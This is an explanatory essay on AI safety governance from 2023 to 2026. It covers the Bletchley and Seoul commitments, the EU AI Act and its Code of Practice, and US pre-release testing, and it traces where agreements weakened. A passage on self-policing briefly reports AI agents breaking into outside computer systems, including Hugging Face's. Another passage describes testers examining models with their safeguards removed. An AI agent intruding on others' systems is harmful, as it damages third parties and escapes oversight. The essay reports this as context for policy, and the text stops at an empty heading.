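# When agreement on AI safety rules met the cost of complying with them

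## What was agreed, and what was left open

AI safety rules are the laws, codes and voluntary promises that governments and companies use to try to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some cover software already used in hiring, lending and policing, while others cover frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, which could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Both kinds of rules had wide support in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on AI safety, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and the EU passed a comprehensive AI law by a large majority.

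Support later weakened in several cases, once legislators and officials had settled who must comply, by what date and under what penalty. Some duties survived intact, and a few became stronger. Judging these cases requires knowing what the parties had originally agreed to and how much they had put off deciding.

### Why people who disagree about AI risk can back the same rule

Two groups of researchers with very different forecasts for AI agree on several safety policies. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* with others, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Their median dates for "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and more cheaply, run from 2030 to 2035. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI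 to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The two groups listed their shared positions in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate models during training and at its end, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection.

A robust policy is one that people who think AI risk is low and people who think it is high can both support, for different reasons. Pessimists want transparency because it could give early warning of dangerous abilities, while optimists expect the same disclosures to calm the debate and want lawmakers to act on facts rather than rumour. Both camps can also support incident reporting, the duty to notify an authority when an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it, because both can use a record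 of real failures as evidence. Outside testing lets people check a company's claims rather than trust them.

Kokotajlo had already tried the idea with a different partner. He and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A few weeks after the veto, they published a joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), in which they called transparency "lower-downside" than other regulation. They also limited what the proposal would demand of companies. A company would announce that a model had reached a major new capability, but would not have to reveal how. It would publish its argument that the model was safe, with sensitive passages blacked out, and no regulator would have to approve it. By 2025, Transformer's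 *We need to know what’s happening with AI* described a growing coalition for transparency that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Anthropic, one of the companies that such rules would bind, also supported transparency. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, it conceded that "views differ" on catastrophic risk and argued that disclosure would help policymakers decide whether they needed further regulation.

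How well such a coalition holds depends largely on the cost of compliance. Suppose that a testing duty would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. A pessimist who puts the chance of that disaster at 1 in 100 should accept up to $1 billion in compliance costs, while an optimist who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should accept no more than $10 million. Both will sign a promise that costs nothing and accept a duty that costs $5 million, but only the pessimist will accept one that costs $50 million. This calculation ignores what the optimist gains from the information itself, and that gain may be why transparency draws wider support than, for example, a licensing scheme.

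*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) described this type of bargain and its weakness before any of the texts below existed. Stix and Maas borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. The parties to such an agreement settle on a practical step and leave their deeper dispute unresolved, which makes sense when nobody can resolve the dispute soon and the problem is urgent. Stix and Maas thought that people worried about present harms from AI and people worried about distant ones could work together in this way. They also warned that the parties may not know the limits of their agreement until it fails or, worse, may agree only on a principle. Their example of an empty formula was "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which they contrasted with a certification scheme that names its safety tests.

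The two sides disagree deeply despite their shared list. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side argued against six theses of the normal-technology view, including the claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of training them to act on human values. Two sides that disagree on this will probably also disagree on how much delay a safety test is worth.

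### What governments and companies signed in 2023

The broadest agreement came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, signatories including China, India, the United States and the EU accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government, as host, described a "shared consensus" on opportunities and risks in its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

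The declaration was much looser about duties. It encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Governments would collaborate "as appropriate", and their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". A government could sign this and then pass a strict law, a weak law or no law at all without violating it. A smaller group of governments went on to discuss testing with ten companies, including Meta and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the governments at that session.

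The companies' own promises were more concrete. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven firms, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight of them. The firms promised "internal and external red-teaming", in which specialists probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and named the areas to cover: biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, a model's use of tools, its capacity to copy itself, and bias. They also promised to guard model weights, the numerical values a model acquires in training, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, this was the first time all these firms had agreed to outside testing before release. In the same article,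 Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, called the package a "bridge" to regulation.

Where the July promises mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, highlighted this condition in a commentary, CNAS (2023). Two months later the administration issued a second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced model. A firm that trailed the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without being covered by the July version, but the September version would apply.

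The Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (PBS, 2023) that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. More specific promises followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### The EU AI Act as first enacted

The AI Act is a binding regulation, and it passed easily. European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions on 13 March 2024, so about 85 percent of the members who took part voted yes. JURIST's *EU officially approves world’s first landmark AI legislation* (2024) reports that the Council, where the national governments sit, adopted it unanimously on 21 May. Legislators had worked on the text for years. The Council settled its position in December 2022, Parliament followed in June 2023, and the two reached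 a compromise that December, according to the chronology at European Sources Online. The governments that voted yes had therefore seen detailed terms, unlike those that signed at Bletchley.

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and leaves most AI alone. Two categories between those extremes matter for the cases that follow.

One set of rules covers high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. Companies that supply these systems must assess and reduce risks, keep logs, meet accuracy standards and allow for human oversight.

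The other branch covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. Their providers must comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most powerful models, those that could pose systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The legislators described systemic risk broadly, including "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" in relation to major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and public health and safety (*Recital 110*, an explanatory paragraph reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). They left much of the practical detail to codes of practice, which Parliament expected nine months after the law entered into force. The code for general-purpose models came out in July 2025.

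The law took force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages. The original schedule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 113*, ran as follows:

- 2 February 2025: the bans.
- 2 August 2025: the duties for general-purpose models, though not yet the fines for their providers.
- 2 August 2026: most of the rest, including the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and the fines for providers of general-purpose models.
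- 2 August 2027: the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products.

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for listed uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Five questions and four kinds of cost

A binding safety rule has to specify who is covered, when they must comply, what they must disclose, who checks, and what happens to those who fail. The three texts differed greatly in how much of this they settled.

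| Question | Bletchley Declaration | White House commitments | AI Act as first enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | "Actors developing frontier AI capabilities", with the frontier defined loosely, as highly capable AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day | Seven firms at first; for several promises, only models above a shifting frontier | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models |
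| By when? | No date | Immediately, until regulation replaces the promises | In stages, February 2025 to August 2027 |
| What must they disclose? | Plans for handling dangerous capabilities, as context allows | Reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests | Training-content summaries, incident reports and technical records, with details to follow |
| Who checks? | Nobody named | Outside experts whom the firms bring in | National authorities; the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models |
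| What is the penalty? | None | None | Fines |

All of these questions are substantive. On coverage, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, rejected the two usual answers, regulating models and regulating their uses, and argued that the law should apply to large developers as companies. Disclosure is also unsettled, and people who favour transparency can still disagree about which documents to require from which firms. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, the non-profit Partnership on AI compared the documentation requirements of eight policy frameworks and warned of an "inconsistent patchwork".

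Each answer also imposes a cost on somebody, and compliance costs come in four kinds. The most visible is the money spent on engineers to run the tests, lawyers to read the statute, and an outside firm to audit the company. Estimates of this spending vary widely, and the cost of delay is even harder to put a figure on. A company that holds a finished model back for a month of testing loses a month of sales, and perhaps its lead over a rival that did not wait.

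Disclosing secrets is a cost even when the paperwork is inexpensive, because a summary of training data or a frank safety report may reveal to competitors how a company built its model. Ball and Kokotajlo allowed for redactions for this reason. Finally, compliance can expose a company to fines and lawsuits. Regulators and claimants can try to hold a company to the safety plan it publishes, and the risk grows when a duty is vague, since the company cannot be sure in advance which effects of a model a court will consider "reasonably foreseeable".

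The four do not affect all companies equally. A large developer can absorb audit fees that would hurt a start-up, but it may have more secrets to lose and is a more lucrative target for lawsuits. Two companies that signed the same promise may therefore object to different clauses of the law that follows it.

### What counts as a breakdown

In the cases that follow, a breakdown means that a party endorsed the aim of a measure, then refused, delayed or weakened the measure once its terms were written down. Showing a breakdown requires evidence of an earlier endorsement (a signature, a vote, a public statement), a text with definite terms, and a later act by the same party against that text.

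The test excludes people who opposed the rules from the start. Forty-six members of the European Parliament voted against the AI Act, and one who later voted to postpone it would not be breaking an agreement. But every national government voted for the Act, so any that later pressed for delay would meet the test. In the United States, Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* described Republican leaders in Congress as embracing laissez-faire on AI, and industry objections as an obstacle to regulation from the outset. A Republican senator who never supported AI rules would therefore not meet the test by voting against one.

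Some cases will be hard to classify. Supporting an aim does not commit a party to every bill meant to serve it, so it matters how close the final text came to what the party had endorsed. Elections also complicate the classification. The Biden administration backed both the Bletchley Declaration and the company commitments, and a reversal by its successor may reflect different convictions more than cost. Even a clear breakdown shows only that the retreat came after the agreement, not why it happened. Legislators sometimes delay a rule because the standards companies need to follow it are not ready, or narrow it because the first draft was bad. Both count as breakdowns here, whether or not the change was wise.

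## Promises to test models before release

The White House commitments of July 2023 left testing to the companies and the outside experts they brought in. Governments wanted to do some of the testing themselves, and they discussed this at the Bletchley summit with ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

### What the companies signed at Bletchley and Seoul

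The statement that the UK government published after the meeting gave developers the job of devising and running safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" for themselves in making sure that outsiders also evaluated frontier models, before and after release, in areas such as national security. The statement contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. It also sets no deadline for handing one over and no minimum period for testing, and it does not describe the access that testers would get.

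Ministers described the result more strongly when they told the UK Parliament that they welcomed commitments from the companies to work with Britain's new AI Safety Institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models". The UK had launched the institute at the summit to run such tests, and its first task was to be ready for the models due in 2024. A company could have refused the institute access without breaching the text it had joined, even though refusing would have broken the commitment that ministers reported.

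The companies made a more exact promise at the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a plan for identifying and responding to severe risks from its models. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that the framework had to name the thresholds at which the company would regard a risk as intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Details of the thresholds were due before the following summit, in France in early 2025.

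Each company set its own thresholds, so it could in principle choose ones its models were unlikely to reach. The signatories also promised less about outside testing than British ministers had claimed was agreed at Bletchley. According to the text reproduced in a forum post, *New voluntary commitments*, they agreed to be "appropriately transparent to external actors" and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in their risk assessments. They promised "sufficient resources" for the work without giving a figure.

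### Who met the deadline

The French summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs on the day of the deadline or in the last days before it. The update log of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the UK government was still adding organisations to its list of signatories on 7 February.

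xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was late. It put out a draft on 10 February that applied only to unspecified future models, promised a final version within three months, missed that date too, and published the final version in August 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025. The French developer Mistral AI, which had signed at Seoul, was not on METR's list.

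Most of the leading developers kept this promise, and the deadline probably helped, since several published within days of it. The promise was also easy to keep. A company had to write a document and post it online, nobody had to approve the contents, and a threshold didn't restrict the company until a model came near it.

### Disputes over access and time

Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading laboratory to have given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to access before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy separate testers in each country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Both objections were practical, and Anthropic soon overcame the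 difficulty Clark described. It gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing the model that June.

The next dispute was about what a company publishes about its tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by calling the March version experimental, although the public could already use it. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK institute.

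The parliamentarians' complaint was fair, but the text gave it weak legal support because the Seoul signatories had promised transparency without saying how soon after a release they would report on a particular model. A model card published three weeks after release is of little use to anyone deciding on the first day whether to use the model, but Google could correctly say that it had missed no written deadline.

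In April 2025, staff and outside groups told the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given them days to evaluate new models, when they had once had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that the work on that model had lasted six months. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten some tests without making them worse, but it helps less when a human specialist needs weeks to discover an ability that nobody had thought to test for. The shorter evaluations broke no commitment, because OpenAI had still tested its models as promised and the companies had never agreed on how long a test should last.

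### Clauses that depend on rivals

Two companies added terms about competitors to their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document it had offered under the Seoul terms, so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that relaxing the requirements did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

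Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company still committed to disclosure, promising regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the old structure.

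Anthropic justified the revision by arguing that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe, because if a careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would determine how fast AI advanced. Critics thought the revision showed that companies abandon voluntary pledges once keeping them becomes expensive, and Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

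Anthropic may be right about the effects of pausing alone, because if several companies are within months of one another, one of them stopping gives the world only those months. But the company also had rivals in 2023, when it made the pledge, and keeping it was easy then because its models were further from the point at which it would have had to stop. As Freshfields summarise it, the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold has no exception for a signatory whose competitors are close behind. Anthropic wrote its own terms and then withdrew the most demanding one, so this counts as a breakdown.

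### Government testing in the United States

Government testing in the United States continued under a new president. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the center's primary role was more or less the same.

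On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, including in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what a model would do for someone who bypassed them. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with the British institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

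These agreements are the best evidence that companies kept the promise ministers had described after Bletchley. Five large American developers now let a government test their models before release, often with the models' safeguards removed. Meta attended the Bletchley session but is not among the five that Tom's Hardware lists. All the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI had no permanent basis in law.

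### The clearance proposal and the 90-day window

In the same week, the administration was considering much stricter rules. Previews of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber capabilities, had alarmed officials. According to the National Law Review, reports in early May described a system that would require developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines before they go on sale.

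The idea did not last the month. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Its replacement was a draft executive order under which companies could choose to give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

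President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony that morning, when executives were already travelling to Washington to attend. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had all spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the order could get in the way of America's lead over China.

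Sacks had reportedly attended briefings on the order that week and indicated he would not oppose it. Kahn, citing Politico, reports that Sacks then told Trump that voluntary vetting would in practice work as a licensing regime and slow releases. He also feared that a later administration could easily make the vetting mandatory.

Musk's part is the most striking, because xAI had signed its testing agreement with CAISI only 16 days earlier. Zuckerberg's company had also taken part in the Bletchley session on testing. Both seem to have accepted government testing in general and then resisted a text that set a number of days for it. The evidence is limited, since neither company replied to Axios's request for comment, and xAI did not withdraw from its agreement. Concerns other than delay also influenced the decision. One Axios source said that Trump "just hates regulation", and another questioned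 why the Treasury should lead on software vulnerabilities. Companies also wondered whether a 90-day review would stop them from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Lennett found it nearly identical to the draft, except that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR called the cut a "minor win for the tech industry" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and added that the fear of a voluntary system becoming mandatory remained.

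Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it early to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order sets no separate waiting period before public release. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that companies would really be free to refuse.

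Thierer's doubt soon looked reasonable. The administration had just disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June it used a different power, export control, to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). By then, Anthropic had lost more than two weeks of sales from both models.

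In Fortune's *The problem with US AI policy* (2026), Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, described the American system as "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said that businesses could not plan without rules. A written duty with a fixed period might cost a company like Microsoft less than an unwritten one.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The order had made the threshold for covered models classified, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies the White House invited to a meeting agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry could not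 see which models it covered. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the text, reports that it excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so nobody outside the arrangement could check whether the companies were keeping to it.

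### Self-policing and embedded evaluators

The companies made two further promises in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems that summer, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Amodei also called for companies to coordinate the pace of development, which would address the problem Anthropic had cited as its reason for abandoning the pause.

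On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that has no legal force. The Associated Press reported at the time that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The chief executives of two signatories, Meta and xAI, had helped to stop the May order. The accord contains no government review period.

It is too early to say whether the companies will keep these promises, and the arrangements for checking are weak. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Anthropic and OpenAI can also limit the access of the evaluation firms they promote, or stop using them, according to the same report. An embedded evaluator could see much more than a government tester who receives a finished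 model for 30 days. But what the public learns depends on whether the evaluator can publish unwelcome findings without losing the job.

### Delay mattered more than money

The companies' recorded objections were about time, repeated tests in different countries, and the chance that a voluntary system would become compulsory. None was about the price of testing. The clearest change to any American text was the cut from 90 days to 30.

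This is unsurprising given what a delay could cost. If a new model would add $1 billion a year to a company's revenue, holding it back for 90 days would cost about $250 million in sales, and 30 days about $80 million. The US testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year for all the models it examines. The actual delay could be shorter than either period, because government testers can work while the company finishes its own checks, but a company racing a competitor will still care about each day.

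Companies accept delay when they control it. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos to selected partners because it feared that hackers would misuse the model. Kahn reports that when Anthropic later wanted to give more companies access, the White House blocked it. Companies resist imposed delays partly because they lose the decision about when to release, as well as sales.

The government's side has had less money. The administration has renamed the American centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press found in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials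 to move to White House*. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

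## Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, like the American testing agreements, but the AI Act's duties bind every provider, whether or not it signs. The Code describes one detailed way to fulfil those duties. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon signed it. Meta refused, although it had promised outside testing in 2023 and published a safety framework under the Seoul commitments.

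### What signing gains a company

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models could pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. Signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently.

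A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act, using its own methods. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a think tank, pointed out in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the company would have to show that its methods meet the Act's requirements as well as the Code does, which takes far more work. The Euronews journalist Cynthia Kroet wrote in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that non-signatories would also face more inspections. The Commission can also give the Code general validity even if no one else signs, which would make it the official yardstick even for companies that had rejected it.

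It is less clear how much protection signing gives. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories get a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. But the Code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could still challenge a signatory that follows every measure.

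### What the safety chapter requires

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expanded these four duties into ten commitments.

A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each main risk, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days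 of approval.

The company may keep developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for errors in its own tests. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company decides this itself, and no official has to approve the release.

The company must send the AI Office a second document, the Model Report, by the day of release. In it, the company justifies its decision to proceed and names the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can release the model with an interim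 report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. A company normally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months.

Outsiders must also evaluate the model before release. They must be financially independent of the company, which has to give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. In 2025, some of OpenAI's testers complained of getting only "days". A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. In the second case, it can still release the model but must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

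Incident reporting has the most exact deadlines. They start when the company learns that its model was involved, and also apply if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the model caused the harm.

| Harm to which the model contributed | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
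| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The public learns much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive information.

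The chapter goes beyond the Seoul commitments mainly by adding deadlines, outside evaluators and a regulator that reads the unredacted documents.

### How the list of risks changed

The Commission appointed 13 experts to write the Code, and they began work in September 2024. About 1,000 participants could comment on their drafts through plenary meetings and workshops, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

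The most contentious provision was the list of risks that every company would have to assess. In the second draft, these systemic risks included nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination", while a separate list covered additional risks that companies could choose to consider. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to make assessing discrimination optional. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, moved discrimination to the optional list.

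Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that month in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). They accused the drafters of narrowing a law that Parliament and the governments had already agreed, and urged Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, was one of those who signed.

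Both the companies and the MEPs could cite the Act's definition of systemic risk. It covers a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, which supports the companies, since even a fairly simple model can discriminate against job applicants. It also names negative effects on fundamental rights, which supports the MEPs. The drafters had to decide which part of the definition should determine the list.

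They settled on something between the two positions. The final chapter has four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Discrimination is not among the systemic risks the code specifies, but signatories must also compile a list of other possible ones. They must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material, and then decide which of the listed risks their model poses. This gives the MEPs more than the optional list they had objected to, but companies keep much of the discretion over which risks apply.

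The Commission still describes the law more broadly than the Code's four risks suggest. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside those four as something providers of the most advanced models must address.

Another dispute was about who should assess the risks. Civil society groups had complained that the third draft shifted this work to the firms that build products on top of a model. The final text requires the provider to assess the model's systemic risks, taking into account the products in which others may use it. It also kept outside evaluation, although someone at a non-profit told the Corporate Europe Observatory investigators that the industry had resisted it. The same person said this resistance was nothing compared with the fight over copyright.

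### Who had the drafters' attention

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the large companies had won their changes through better access. Model developers attended separate workshops with the experts chairing the working groups, and the reported list of invitations included 15 American firms, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations couldn't attend and, according to the investigators' sources, never received the minutes that the organisers had committed to send them. In the general meetings, these organisations had to submit questions in advance through an app and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. According to a participant from the rights group Article 19, the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible by then.

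Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage through the same channels. Google had made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers.

The workshops are hard to reconcile with Regnier's answer, because most participants couldn't use them. They were held for a respectable reason, since the drafters needed to know whether companies could carry out the measures, and the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, thought the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise". Not sharing the minutes is harder to defend. Nemitz and Oueslati also wrote in June 2025 that the Commission had given a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

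It is harder to show whether access changed the result. The Google and Microsoft papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted, and the third draft matched their wishes on discrimination. But the drafters may have had their own reasons, and both campaign groups oppose corporate lobbying on principle. The companies' influence probably came mostly from their freedom not to sign. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the large developers, so the drafters had to offer them enough to get them to sign.

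### The American letter

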